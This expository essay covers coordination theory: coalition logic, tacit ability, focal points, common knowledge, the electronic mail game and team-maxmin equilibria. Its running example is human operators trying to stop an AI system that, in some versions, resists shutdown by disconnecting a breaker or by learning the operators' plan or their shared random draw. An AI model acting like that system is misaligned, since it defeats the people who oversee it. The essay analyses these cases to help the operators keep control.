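All of this concerns games with exactly two agents. Hawke shows that the definition fails when applied unchanged to three. In his example, a and b share a goal, and c is an outsider. If a and b both choose action 1, they succeed whatever c does. If they choose any other pair of actions, they may fail, but an agent who chooses 0 can still succeed by luck.

They should both choose 1, and each can rely on the other to see this. But under the definition they have no tacit ability. Action 0 does not guarantee failure, so nothing is deleted. Action 1 then does not guarantee success, because the partner may still choose 0.

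To repair the definition, Hawke tentatively proposes also deleting any action that its agent knows belongs to no *winning* joint action, meaning one that achieves the goal whatever outsiders do. In his example, this deletes action 0 for both agents, and action 1 is then certain to succeed. The repaired definition extends the original, since the two agree in two-agent games. He expects many further subtleties with larger groups.

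The operators are a similar case if the AI system can disconnect breaker B, but not breaker A, as they pull. If all three pull A, the system is sure to stop, but if all three pull B, it stops only if it has left B connected. Under the original definition, pulling B remains an option because it might work. The repaired definition rules B out because no winning joint action includes it, so all three operators pull A and have tacit ability to stop the system.

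The repair also has an odd consequence if the AI system joins the coalition and so shares the goal of being stopped. Three pulls of B then become part of a winning joint action, because the system can contribute by leaving B connected. No action is deleted, and no member has an action that guarantees a stop, so the enlarged coalition has no tacit ability. The law that adding a member never removes an ability, which holds for two agents, therefore fails here. The result makes some sense because, while the system was an opponent, the operators could tell from its threat to breaker B which breaker to choose. A helpful system gives them no such guidance.

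### The three operators again

In the original story the AI system cannot affect the breakers at all. Breaker A belongs to a winning joint action, and so does breaker B. The repaired definition therefore deletes nothing, and no operator has a pull that guarantees a stop:

[C]stop is true, and ((C))stop is false

The strangers have coalitional ability but not tacit ability, which fits the intuition that their power over the system is incomplete. They are better off against a system that can disconnect B than against one that can do nothing to the breakers, provided the interference is common knowledge.

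The formula ((C))stop is false for the trained crew too. Their agreement to pull A is not part of the game form, so the logic does not determine whether a particular group is coordinated. Whoever applies the logic has to decide which of the two formulas describes the group, and for a large population that may be the harder question.

For groups in which only some members can communicate, Hawke sketches a richer language that lists which subgroups can talk among themselves. Suppose two of the operators have a telephone line and the third is cut off. The two can agree on a breaker, but they still have to guess whether the third will pull A or B, so the three cannot guarantee a stop. If each operator who is cut off tosses a coin, the line raises the chance of success from one in four to one in two. With 31 operators, a line connecting thirty of them would raise it from about one in a billion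 to one in two, but the formula would still be false, because tacit ability, like coalitional ability, requires guaranteed success.

Removing an option can help more than the telephone line does. If the third operator's room has no breaker B, and this is common knowledge, then pulling B can never be part of a stop. The other two operators therefore rule out B and everyone pulls A, so the strangers have tacit ability without communicating.

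### Discarding worse strategies

Minimally rational agents avoid only actions that are certain to fail. Hawke gives a game in which each agent has three actions and more demanding reasoning helps.

| | b chooses 0 | b chooses 1 | b chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a chooses 0 | Failure | Success | Success |
| a chooses 1 | Success | Success | Failure |
| a chooses 2 | Success | Failure | Failure |

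No action here guarantees success or failure, so the pair has no tacit ability. But b has no reason to choose 2, because 1 succeeds whenever 2 does and in one further case. If a can count on b to see this, she can choose 1, which succeeds against both of b's remaining actions. Game theorists say that 1 *dominates* 2, and agents whom Hawke calls *robustly rational* never choose a dominated action. They can enforce more than minimally rational agents can, but they are a less realistic model of how people reason.

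Ten years earlier, *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability* (Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance, 2007) had defined joint ability through repeated reasoning of this sort. A strategy specifies an agent's action in every situation and may use only what the agent knows at the time. Each member starts with all of her strategies and, in each round, discards any for which she has a better one. One strategy is better than another if she believes that it works whenever the other does, given the strategies that the rest of the group have kept, and does not believe the reverse. The rounds continue without end, and the strategies that are never discarded are the members' *preferred* ones. The group has joint ability if every combination of preferred strategies achieves the goal.

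Much of the interest is in what the members believe about one another. Ghaderi and colleagues consider two agents, P and Q, who act in turn. P moves first, and Q sees the move. Q knows that P knows whether a certain fact holds. For example, there might be a lamp that only P can see, and a button in front of each agent. The table lists three goals, from hardest to easiest.

| If the lamp is on | If the lamp is off | Joint ability |
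|---|---|---|
| P presses and Q doesn't | Q presses and P doesn't | Yes |
| Q doesn't press | Q presses | No |
| Q doesn't press | Q presses, or neither does | Yes |

Under the strictest goal, P has to press exactly when the lamp is on. Q can therefore tell from P's behaviour whether the lamp is on, and do the opposite of what P does.

The middle goal causes trouble because it leaves P free to do anything. P could still press when the lamp is on, but could just as well press when it is off, and Q doesn't know which code P is using. Ghaderi and colleagues stress that the pair fails because it has at least two promising plans that are incompatible, not because it has none.

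Under the easiest goal, the pair regains its ability. When the lamp is off, P can secure the goal by not pressing, so P will not press. Q can then safely never press, because that is what the goal requires if the lamp is on, and if it is off, neither of them has pressed. So a team can lose an ability and then regain it as its goal becomes easier. Monotonicity fails here, as it does in Hawke's logic, although the definition of ability is quite different.

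A true belief about another member may not be enough for coordination. Suppose Q correctly believes that P knows whether the lamp is on, but wrongly thinks that P believes it is off. Ghaderi and colleagues prove that joint ability then no longer follows, even for the strictest goal. They also show that a group may lack joint ability even when one member has a strategy that would always succeed, because that member may not know that they have one. Hawke's definition counts such a group as able, since it assumes that everyone knows how the game works.

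Private knowledge can also undermine joint ability. Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance, in *On Joint Ability in the Presence of Sensing*, describe a safe with two locks, which P and Q must open in exactly four alternating moves without setting off the alarm. Each move either reads the combination of one lock or presses a button on it. If P can work only on the first lock and Q only on the second, they can open the safe whatever they know beforehand, even if neither sees what the other does. If each can work on both locks and neither can see the other's moves, joint ability is no longer guaranteed. One might already know enough to open the safe alone and start doing so, while the other, unaware, follows a different plan.

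The two approaches give the same result for the three operators. If the operators pull in turn without seeing each other's pulls, neither breaker is better than the other, so everyone keeps both options, and some of the remaining combinations fail. If the pulls are visible, the group has joint ability, because the second and third operators do better by copying the first, whichever breaker the first one pulls.

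### The goal that both definitions take for granted

Hawke assumes that coalition members cannot communicate, but he explicitly keeps the assumption in Pauly's definition that they act entirely for the coalition. Two prisoners who would each gain by betraying the other would probably not cooperate just because they could talk. They would also need binding commitments to a common goal. Since members of the coalition are already committed in this way, Hawke can treat the ability to communicate and the ability to coordinate as the same thing.

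Ghaderi and colleagues ask whether a team knows enough to reach a goal if its members choose to pursue it. Each member ranks strategies only by whether they achieve that goal. In game theory terms, each gets a payoff of 1 if the team succeeds and 0 if it fails, so no member can gain from failure or prefer one way of succeeding to another.

A bribe therefore makes no difference to either definition. In the version of the story where one room has no breaker B, the three strangers have tacit ability to stop the system. If somebody pays the first operator to pull B, the formula is still true even though the system keeps running.

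Besides ruling out conflicts of interest, the assumption of a shared goal lets members predict one another. Goranko and Hawke's earlier paper, *On the Dynamics of Information and Abilities of Players in Multi-Player Games*, describes a game in which one player makes one of two moves and a second player must respond without knowing which. The right response to one move is the wrong response to the other, so the second player cannot guarantee success. But if the second player learns what the first one wants, and only one of the two moves guarantees it, the second player can infer the move and respond correctly. Knowing the first player's goal is enough, even though the second player has a different one.

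A group can also fail to reach a goal that all its members want, if they don't know that they all want it. In the game with three actions each, a chooses 1 because she is sure that b wants the goal and will therefore avoid 2. If b wants it just as much but a doesn't know that, she cannot rule out that b will choose 2, and she has no basis for choosing between 0 and 1. Many people might all want an AI system stopped and still be in her position, because none of them knows which of the others want it too.

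## What members can work out alone and what messages add

Tacit ability requires a coalition's members only to rule out actions that would defeat the goal and then look for one that cannot fail. People can often work out more than that without communicating. Anything they can't work out has to come from another source, such as a shared custom, a second attempt or a message.

In *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017) study how far players can coordinate by reasoning alone. In their *win-lose coordination games*, all players choose at the same time and either all win or all lose. The rules and the shared goal are common knowledge, as in Hawke's logic, but the players share no conventions.

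### From obvious rules to debatable ones

Goranko and colleagues call a principle *purely rational* if every ideally rational player would follow it in every game. They leave "ideally rational" undefined and argue for each principle on its merits, but admit that stronger principles are harder to justify. The table lists the main principles that compare the results of a player's actions. Each solves every game that the principles above it solve, and some others.

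| Principle | What each player does |
|---|---|
| Basic individual rationality | Takes an action that is sure to win, if there is one, and otherwise avoids any that is sure to lose |
| Basic collective rationality | Does the same, then repeats the reasoning on the actions that remain, trusting the others to have done so too |
| Improved basic individual rationality | Takes an *optimal* action, if there is one, and otherwise avoids any that is sure to lose |
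| Collective optimal choices | Takes an optimal action, if there is one, and repeats the reasoning on the actions that remain |
| Collective rational choices | Discards every action for which there is a better one, and repeats the reasoning on the actions that remain |

An action is optimal if it wins in every case where any of the player's other actions would win. One action is better than another if it wins in every case where the other wins, and in at least one more.

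Basic collective rationality is equivalent to the reasoning behind Hawke's tacit ability. With two players, it solves the same games as the two principles below it in the table, so those principles solve more games only in larger groups.

Players who repeat the reasoning have to discard actions in step with one another. In the second of Hawke's five games, two people succeed unless both choose 1, so either can guarantee success by choosing 0. But a player who assumes that the other will choose 0 may conclude that 1 would work just as well. If both reason this way and choose 1, they fail.

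### The three robbers

Three robbers, Casper, Jesper and Jonathan, want to steal a cake from a bakery. They can break in through the front door, which takes a crowbar, or creep in through a dark basement, which takes a lantern. Either way they need a ladder to reach the cake. Casper has the crowbar, Jesper the ladder and Jonathan the lantern. They are still arguing about which way to go in when a constable turns up and they scatter. Each must now decide alone which entrance to go to.

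The theft succeeds if Casper and Jesper both go to the front door, wherever Jonathan goes. It also succeeds if Jesper and Jonathan both go to the basement, wherever Casper goes. These cases cover four of the eight combinations, so the robbers would get the cake half the time if each tossed a coin to choose. No robber has a choice that is sure to succeed or sure to fail, so neither of the first two principles helps.

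But if Jesper goes to the front door, Casper has to be there with the crowbar, and if Jesper goes to the basement, it makes no difference where Casper is. The front door is therefore optimal for Casper, and by the same reasoning the basement is optimal for Jonathan. Jesper has no optimal choice, because each entrance is right only if the robber with the matching tool is there. However, with Casper at the front door and Jonathan in the basement, the theft succeeds whichever way Jesper goes.

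### Reasons that apply equally to two choices

The robbers can reach the same answer by symmetry. If Casper is swapped with Jonathan and the front door with the basement, the list of successful combinations stays the same. Any reason for Casper to go to the basement would therefore be an equally good reason for Jonathan to go to the front door. If they both acted on such a reason, the theft would fail wherever Jesper went, so Casper should avoid the basement and Jonathan should avoid the front door.

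Goranko and colleagues turn this into a general principle. Two choices are *structurally equivalent* if some renaming of the choices and players turns one into the other and leaves the game unchanged. A player should avoid a choice, if possible, when every combination that includes it could be turned into a losing one by swapping equivalent choices. They compare part of this principle to Douglas Hofstadter's *superrationality*, the idea that players who know they reason alike should expect to choose alike.

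People can also use symmetry to solve games that they can't solve by comparing results. Suppose a walker has to wait in one of three valleys, and her friend has to choose one of five paths without knowing where she is. One path leads to the first valley, two lead to the second and two to the third. No valley or path is better than another, since each is right for some choice by the other person. But the second and third valleys are exactly alike, so the two people have no shared reason to prefer either one. The first valley is the only one with a single path, so they can meet there.

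The walker has to trust her friend to reason this way. If he picked a path at random, he would reach the first valley one time in five and each of the others two times in five.

Symmetry and the comparison of results each solve some games that the other does not. Goranko and colleagues prove that a player can always follow both. The combination is the strongest principle they suggest as purely rational, but they leave open whether a stronger one exists.

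Beyond that point, sensible rules start to conflict. Suppose two people can meet at a kiosk or in a hall with two doors, and in the hall it doesn't matter who uses which door. Someone who expects the other to choose at random among the kiosk and the two doors should go to the hall, because either door leads to a meeting for two of the other's three choices, while the kiosk does so for only one. Someone who looks for the simplest solution should go to the kiosk, because it is the only place where they can meet in just one way. Either rule works if both people follow it, but they miss each other if they follow different ones. Goranko and colleagues suggest that neither rule is purely rational.

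They also point out that the case for the hall depends on the other person choosing at random. Two people who have no particular faith in each other's rationality may therefore both accept it and meet, while two who are each sure that the other is rational may fail to meet, because the argument no longer applies. Which rule people favour is an empirical question. Goranko and colleagues ran experiments on some two-player games and put one test online for readers to take before and after reading the 2017 paper, but the paper gives no results.

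### Why equal meeting places defeat reasoning

Some games cannot be solved by any reasoning of this sort. Suppose that *n* people lose one another in a city with *m* equally good meeting places, and they succeed only if they all go to the same one. With three people and two places, this is the three operators' problem.

Goranko and colleagues prove that such people cannot be sure of meeting if their reasoning is *structural*, meaning that it depends on which combinations win and not on the names of the people or places. All the places play the same role in this game, so if structural reasoning permits a person to go to the station, it also permits them to go to the museum. One person may therefore go to the station and another to the museum without either making a mistake.

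Such people can do no better on a single attempt than choose at random. The chance that they all meet is *m* × (1/*m*)ⁿ, or 1/*m*ⁿ⁻¹. This is one in four for the three operators and one in a billion for ten people with ten places.

People could agree in advance on an arbitrary rule, such as always favouring actions that win against a prime number of the others' combinations. Some rules of this kind can solve games that pure reasoning cannot, and Goranko and colleagues show that one suitable rule would solve every game that any structural reasoning can solve. But even that rule would not help people choose between equal meeting places, because it treats them all the same.

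But if the players can use names, they can solve every game by agreeing on a single rule, which is to list the winning combinations alphabetically and choose the first.

### Focal points and conventions

Real meeting places do have names, histories and reputations. Sugden's *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* retells one of the philosopher's examples, set in 1910. A traveller from Leicester has told a friend in London when her train will arrive. When it is too late to get in touch, they realise that two trains arrive at that time, a Midland Railway train at St Pancras and a Great Central train at Marylebone. They don't care which station they meet at, but both know that the Midland runs more trains on the route and carries more passengers, so they may both settle on St Pancras.

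The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a *focal point*. It stands out, and each person can expect the other to notice this and to expect the same in return. The game form doesn't include what makes the option stand out, so it would be the same if the Great Central were the busier line. Schelling thought that finding a focal point could depend on "imagination more than on logic", and he expected no general theory for finding one. In his view, people look for any clue that the others are likely to recognise as the clue, whether or not it is a good reason for anything else.

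Schelling asked what he called an "unscientific sample" of people how they would choose in various coordination problems. Sugden reports that he, Judith Mehta and Chris Starmer later confirmed Schelling's findings in controlled experiments with financial incentives. People are thus better at these problems than the proof about meeting places suggests, because they don't ignore names.

The operators' breakers have names too. Suppose each operator has a nine in ten chance of pulling A because it comes first in the alphabet. Three operators would then match 73% of the time, compared with 25% if they tossed coins. But 31 operators would match only about 4% of the time, so a clue that helps a small group may do little for a large one that needs everyone to match.

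People who each reason alone may be unable to settle on an option even when it is plainly better. In another of Sugden's examples, a footballer can pass left or right, and a team-mate must run left or right to meet the ball. If both go left, they have a 10% chance of scoring; if both go right, 11%; otherwise, none. Almost anyone would say that they should go right. But going right is best for each player only if the other does too, so neither has an independent reason to choose it.

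The philosopher David Hodgson drew attention to this difficulty. Sugden credits him with pioneering *team reasoning*, in which each player asks "what should we do?" and then does their own part. In effect, each player imagines the single protagonist of coalition logic choosing for the whole team. This helps the footballers, because one joint action is best, but it doesn't tell the three operators which breaker to pull, because two joint actions are equally good.

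People who face the same problem repeatedly may come to rely on a *convention*. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), described a convention as a regularity in behaviour that people follow because they expect one another to follow it. Nobody has to agree to it explicitly. Most words got their meanings this way, whereas the use of the metric system owes more to explicit agreement. Two drivers who meet on a narrow street can avoid a collision if they share a convention of swerving right.

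A past success may not be enough to create a convention among purely rational people. The fact that two friends met at St Pancras last year gives one of them a reason to go there today only if she expects the other to treat it as a reason. Gilbert (1990), in *Rationality, coordination, and convention*, argues that neither a successful precedent nor common knowledge of everyone's personal principles secures coordination, and that people may need commitments like those that agreements create. *Can we Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (1996) criticises several explanations of how rational individuals learn to coordinate for already assuming some convention.

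Real people follow precedents, so this is mainly an objection to explaining conventions by rationality alone. But in an unprecedented emergency, there may be no earlier success to copy.

### Trying again

People who fail to match can learn from the failure if they see what everyone did. In *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021) study a game in which two players repeatedly try to pick the same one of several indistinguishable options, and see each other's choices after every round. Except when there are three options, this is the hardest two-player coordination game of its size, meaning that the best method takes longest on average.

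With three options, the players can be sure of matching by the second round, because if they pick different options at first, they can both pick the remaining one next. With two options, nothing sets either option apart after a failed round, so the players might keep mismatching for ever, like two people who meet on a pavement and keep stepping to the same side.

| Number of options | Rounds needed to be sure of a match | Best average number of rounds |
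|---|---|---|
| 2 | No guarantee possible | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1⅔ |
| 4 | No guarantee possible | 2½ |
| 5 | 3 | 2⅓ |
| 6 | No guarantee possible | 2⅔ |
| 7 | 4 | 2⁵⁄₇ |

The guarantee comes from a method that Kuusisto and Rönnholm call *loop avoidance*. When the number of options is odd, this means avoiding every option that either player has already tried. Each failure uses up two options, so if the players keep failing, one untried option eventually remains and both choose it. When the number is even, the players can use up every option without matching, and Kuusisto and Rönnholm prove that no other method can guarantee a match either.

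Their other method, *wait-or-move*, is faster on average than loop avoidance when there are six or more options. If the players fail to match in the first round, each tosses a coin in every later round to decide whether to repeat their own first choice or switch to the other player's. This gives them a one-in-two chance of matching each time. The average is 3 − 2/*m* rounds for *m* options, so it stays below three however many options there are. With seven options, the players therefore have to choose between a lower average and a guaranteed limit, because loop avoidance takes three rounds on average but never more than four.

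Kuusisto and Rönnholm leave larger groups for later work, but the case of three operators is simple enough to work out. Suppose a display in each room shows everyone's last pull and the breakers have reset. If the operators failed to match on the first attempt, two pulled one breaker and the third pulled the other. They can all follow the majority and stop the system on the second attempt. They would also succeed if they all followed the minority, so each must expect the others to find the majority the more natural choice. They also need the display and a system that does no irreparable harm after the first failure.

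### Messages that may not arrive

A message can settle a choice on the first attempt if everyone receives it and can rely on the others having received it. Suppose the two generals can now send messengers, but the enemy may capture any of them. The first general sends word to attack at dawn. She doesn't know whether her messenger got through, and she won't attack alone, so the second general sends a confirmation. Now he doesn't know whether the confirmation got through, and without it she may stay in camp. She could confirm that she received it, but again she wouldn't know whether her messenger got through.

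Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990) that no finite number of messages solves this problem. If the generals' plan ensures that neither ever attacks alone and that neither attacks when no message gets through, then they never attack at all.

1. Of all the cases in which they attack, take one in which the fewest messages arrive. At least one must arrive.
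2. Consider the last message to arrive. Its sender hears nothing afterwards, so everything would look the same to her if the enemy had captured that messenger and all later ones.
3. She would therefore attack in that case too. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other would also attack.
4. But then they would attack after one fewer message had arrived, which contradicts the choice made in step 1.

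So no such plan exists. Halpern and Moses show that the same is true if every message eventually arrives but there is no limit on how long it may take.

The difficulty is that the generals need common knowledge of the plan. If the first general's message arrives, the second general knows the plan. From his confirmation she learns that he knows it, and from her next message he learns that she knows this. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge, but common knowledge requires infinitely many.

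A guaranteed joint attack does require common knowledge. This follows from a rule in the axiom system of *Coalition Logic with Individual, Distributed and Common Knowledge* (Ågotnes and Alechina, 2015): if a statement's truth always ensures that everyone knows it, then it is common knowledge whenever it is true. Under a plan that never lets a general attack alone, "we are both attacking" is such a statement, because a general who attacks can be sure that the other is attacking too.

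Some coordination is possible despite the theorem. Generals who agreed last year to attack on the first of May need no messengers, and the proof doesn't cover them because they attack even if no message arrives. The difficulty arises when the right action depends on news that only some members have. Even then, a loudspeaker in the operators' three rooms could create common knowledge at once, if it were common knowledge that the loudspeaker never fails and that everybody is listening.

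### When confirmations make things worse

Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) shows that even a hundred confirmations may not be as good as common knowledge in practice. In his game, recast here with the generals, they do best on most days if both stay in camp, and on a few days if both attack. If both do the right thing for that day, each gains *M*. A general who attacks alone loses *L*, which is more than *M*, and all other results are worth nothing.

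Only the first general knows whether it is an attack day. If it is, the generals' computers exchange messages automatically. Hers sends one to the second general's, his confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of being lost, and the exchange ends when one is. The generals then see how many messages their own computers sent and decide what to do.

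On an ordinary day the first general stays in camp. If the second general's computer has sent nothing, it is probably an ordinary day, so he stays in camp too. Suppose the first general's computer has sent exactly one message. Either that message or the second general's confirmation was lost. It is slightly more likely that the message was lost, with a probability of 1/(2 − ε), because the confirmation could be lost only if the message had arrived. If the message was lost, the second general is in camp. The first general would lose more by attacking alone than she could gain from a joint attack, so she stays in camp as well.

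The second general is in the same position if his computer has sent exactly one confirmation, and the argument repeats for every higher number. If one message in a hundred is lost, the computers send a hundred messages on average before they stop, yet two perfectly rational generals never attack. Rubinstein found it hard to believe that a real player who saw the number 17 on the screen would not attack.

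But the generals don't need certainty. Suppose the automatic confirmations are turned off, so that the first general's computer sends one message and nothing comes back. If *M* is 1, *L* is 2 and one message in a hundred goes missing, attacking is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2, or 0.97, to the first general, as long as the second attacks whenever he gets the message. If he gets it, he knows that it is an attack day and that she will attack, so he does best to attack too. They succeed on 99 attack days out of a hundred.

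So the confirmations were the problem, because somebody's last message always goes unanswered, and when a reply is expected, its absence is evidence that the message didn't arrive. Without confirmations, the first general can be 99% sure that her message arrived.

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet gave the general version of this reply in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (1989). They replace knowledge with belief at or above some probability *p*. A fact is *common p-belief* when everyone thinks it has a probability of at least *p*, everyone thinks it at least that probable that everyone thinks so, and so on without end. If *p* is close enough to 1, players can do almost as well as with common knowledge. A single message that usually arrives can produce common *p*-belief, but a long exchange of confirmations may not.

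When a large group needs every member to act, even highly reliable messages can fail to reach everyone. If one operator sends "pull A" to thirty others and each message has a 99% chance of arriving, all thirty receive it only about 74% of the time. Sending each operator three copies by independent routes would raise this to more than 99.99%. If the task needed only 25 of the thirty, the extra copies would add little.

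### Knowledge that nobody has yet

So far, everyone has known which joint actions would win. *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions* (Jiang, Zhang and Perrussel, 2015) considers groups in which some members don't. In its example, somebody hides a ball under one of two shells. One guesser sees where the ball goes but isn't allowed to choose a shell. Another must choose a shell but hasn't seen where the ball went. Neither can guarantee a win alone, but together they can if the first tells the second where the ball is.

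Coalition logic's own formula overstates what the second guesser can do here. If the ball is on the left, choosing the left shell wins, and if it is on the right, choosing the right shell wins. In either state, the guesser has an action that guarantees a win, so under the formula the guesser is able to win alone.

Ågotnes and Alechina distinguish having an ability, knowing that one has it, and knowing how to use it. The second guesser has the ability in coalition logic's sense and knows it, since one of the two shells must be right, but doesn't know which to choose. They can express the first two notions by combining the ability operator with a knowledge operator, but the third needs a different operator because their models don't record which action is which. They still find ability without knowledge useful because it distinguishes groups that could succeed if they learned enough from groups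 that would fail however much they learned.

How knowledge is spread among a group's members also matters. Suppose only one of many valves stops a gas leak. The members of a coalition may have only distributed knowledge of which one it is, with each holding a different clue and the clues together identifying the valve. If each has read the answer privately, everybody knows it, but they may not know that the others do. It is common knowledge if they all heard it in the same announcement and saw one another listening.

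In many logics of ability under uncertainty, a coalition has an ability only if every member knows that the plan will work, or only if this is common knowledge. Jiang and colleagues object that a coalition can then lose an ability by gaining a member. Suppose the guesser who saw the ball also chooses. That guesser can win alone, but under these definitions the pair cannot, because the other guesser doesn't know where the ball is.

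They therefore require only distributed knowledge. On their definition, a coalition can force an outcome if it has a joint strategy that works in every situation its members could not rule out by pooling what they know. Each member's part of the strategy may depend on the pooled information. Under this definition, adding a member never takes away an ability the coalition had, and superadditivity and regularity hold as they do in coalition logic.

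How much knowledge a coalition needs depends on the task. In the shell game, it is enough for the guesser who chooses to learn where the ball is. The other guesser doesn't need to know that the message arrived. Generals who must never attack alone need common knowledge that the attack is on. Any coalition needs at least distributed knowledge to be sure of success, because the members cannot rule out failure if their pooled information is consistent with the plan failing.

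Jiang and colleagues explicitly assume that the members share what they know before acting. Sharing is not a move in the game, so it takes no time, cannot fail and needs nobody to start it. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the members coordinate their strategies, so the coalition behaves like a single agent with all the members' knowledge. Sharing knowledge alone would not make the members act as one, since the three operators know all about the breakers and can still fail to match.

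In a large population, sharing knowledge may be the hardest part. Suppose one engineer knows the command that shuts down an AI system, and an operator on another continent has access to the console but doesn't know the command. On this definition, the two can shut the system down even if neither has heard of the other, and so can any larger coalition that includes them both.

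## How much an uncoordinated group loses against a single opponent

The formulas for ability are either true or false, so they don't distinguish three strangers who stop the AI system one time in four from 31 strangers who stop it once in a billion attempts. Neither group can guarantee a stop. Probabilities show how much each group loses by not coordinating.

In the original story, if *k* operators each choose at random among *m* breakers, they all pick the same one with probability *m*¹⁻ᵏ. The same is true of people choosing among equally good meeting places. If the operators agree on a breaker beforehand, they always succeed.

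An agreement between the operators removes the whole loss here, even if it is public, because nothing the system does affects the breakers. Their problem is harder when the opponent can respond to what it expects them to do.

### A hidden live breaker

In the version of the story where the system secretly disconnects one of the two breakers and stops only if all three operators pull the live one, neither side can force its outcome.

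The plan "everyone pulls A" now fails completely if the system learns of it, because the system will leave B live. The operators have to choose unpredictably, which they can do together or separately.

To randomize together, the group could toss one coin in advance and seal the result in three envelopes, one for each member. They then all pull A or all pull B, with equal probability, and stop the system half the time whichever breaker is live. If the system also chooses the live breaker by tossing a coin, they cannot do better, because any three pulls have at most an even chance of all hitting the live breaker.

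If each operator tosses a separate fair coin, all three pull the live breaker only one time in eight. Biased coins don't help. If the operators pull A with probabilities *p*, *q* and *r*, they succeed with probability *pqr* when A is live and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) when B is live. The product of these two probabilities is *p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*) × *r*(1 − *r*), which is at most 1/64 because each of the three factors is at most 1/4. So at least one of the two probabilities is at most 1/8, and the system can leave the corresponding breaker live.

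| How the operators choose | Original breakers | One hidden live breaker |
|---|---|---|
| All pull A, and the system knows it | 1 | 0 |
| One shared random draw | 1 | 1/2 |
| Separate coin tosses | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| *k* operators, *m* breakers, shared draw | 1 | 1/*m* |
| *k* operators, *m* breakers, separate draws | 1/*m*ᵏ⁻¹ | 1/*m*ᵏ |

Separate tosses do badly because six of the eight combinations, such as A, A and B, fail whichever breaker is live. A shared draw never produces them. *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues, 2021) describes the same game with two team members, who succeed one time in four when they randomize separately and one time in two with a shared signal. Each additional member halves the success rate for separate tosses but doesn't change the rate for a shared draw. With 31 operators,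 separate tosses succeed about once in two billion attempts, while a shared draw still succeeds half the time.

The shared draw has to stay secret until the system has chosen. If the system reads one of the envelopes, the operators always fail, so they would have done better with separate tosses. If the system finds out the result with probability *s*, the operators succeed with probability (1 − *s*)/2, which is more than the 1/8 they get from separate tosses only if *s* is less than 3/4. A group whose members can communicate may therefore still be unable to use a shared draw if its opponent can listen in.

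### The best that separate draws can do

Economists and computer scientists study such games with a *team*, a coalition whose members all receive the same payoff, playing against an opponent who loses whatever the team gains. von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, worked out what the team can achieve when its members may talk before the game but not during it. They can agree on the probabilities that each will use, but each must make their own random draw. The team's best guaranteed payoff is then

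max over *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ of min over *y* of *u*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₖ, *y*)

Here *xᵢ* is member *i*'s *mixed strategy* (the probability of each of that member's actions), *y* is the opponent's strategy, and *u* is the team's expected payoff. The team chooses the probabilities that maximize its worst-case expected payoff, as if the opponent would learn the probabilities but not the actions drawn from them. In the game with the hidden live breaker, every operator should toss a fair coin, and the value is 1/8.

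Von Stengel and Koller proved that the opponent always has some reply that turns the team's best strategies into a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. They called this a *team-maxmin equilibrium* and proved that no other equilibrium is better for the team. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extends both results to games with infinitely many actions and gives a short argument for the second. In any equilibrium, the opponent's reply holds the team to the worst case for the strategies its members are using, and the team-maxmin strategies have the best worst case.

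In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but several operators may gain by changing together. Suppose the operators and the system all toss fair coins. An operator who switches to always pulling A gains nothing, because the other two still match the live breaker only one time in four. If all three switched to A together, they would succeed half the time, since the system leaves A live half the time. They would keep this gain only until the system noticed and began to leave B live. As Iimura notes, von Stengel and Koller stressed that the opponent's equilibrium strategy is vulnerable in this way to several members changing at once.

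### The price of uncorrelation

In the hidden-breaker game, three operators do four times as well with a shared draw as with separate ones. In *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017) call this ratio the *price of uncorrelation* and determine how large it can be across games. It is the team's best guaranteed payoff under a *correlated strategy*, in which one shared random draw tells every member what to do, divided by its team-maxmin value. If there are *n* players including the opponent, each has *m* actions, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible ratio is *m*ⁿ⁻².

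The hidden-breaker game reaches this limit. With *m* breakers and *n* − 1 operators, a shared draw succeeds with probability 1/*m*. If the operators draw separately, the argument about biased coins still applies. The product of the probabilities of a unanimous pull, taken over all *m* breakers, is largest when every operator gives each breaker a probability of 1/*m*. At least one breaker therefore has a probability of a unanimous pull no greater than 1/*m*ⁿ⁻¹, and the system leaves that one live. A shared draw is thus *m*ⁿ⁻² times as likely to succeed as the best separate draws.

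To show that no game has a higher ratio, Basilico and colleagues turn any correlated strategy into a separate strategy for each team member and check how much the team loses.

1. Suppose the team's best correlated strategy guarantees a payoff of *v*.
2. Choose one member, who will now take each action exactly as often as the correlated strategy would have told her to.
3. Each of the other *n* − 2 members chooses with equal probability among the actions that the correlated strategy sometimes gives them. There are at most *m* of these, so each has a probability of at least 1/*m*.
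4. Take any joint action that the correlated strategy used with probability *p*. The chosen member does her part of it with probability at least *p*, and each of the others does theirs with probability at least 1/*m*. They therefore carry it out with probability at least *p*/*m*ⁿ⁻².
5. No payoff is negative, so the team gets at least *v*/*m*ⁿ⁻² whatever the opponent does.

For three operators and the system, *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, so the limit is 2² = 4, which equals the ratio of 1/2 to 1/8.

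Most members ignore how often the correlated strategy uses each action. Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, point out that if every member copied those frequencies instead, there would be no limit to the loss. Suppose a plan has the three operators all pull A on 99 days in a hundred and all pull B on the other day. If each separately pulls B one day in a hundred, they all pull it on one day in a million. If only one does this and the others toss fair coins, they all pull B on one day in 400.

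### Teams that have not agreed on anything

Team-maxmin strategies still assume that the members chose their probabilities together beforehand. Members who choose separately may end up in a far worse equilibrium.

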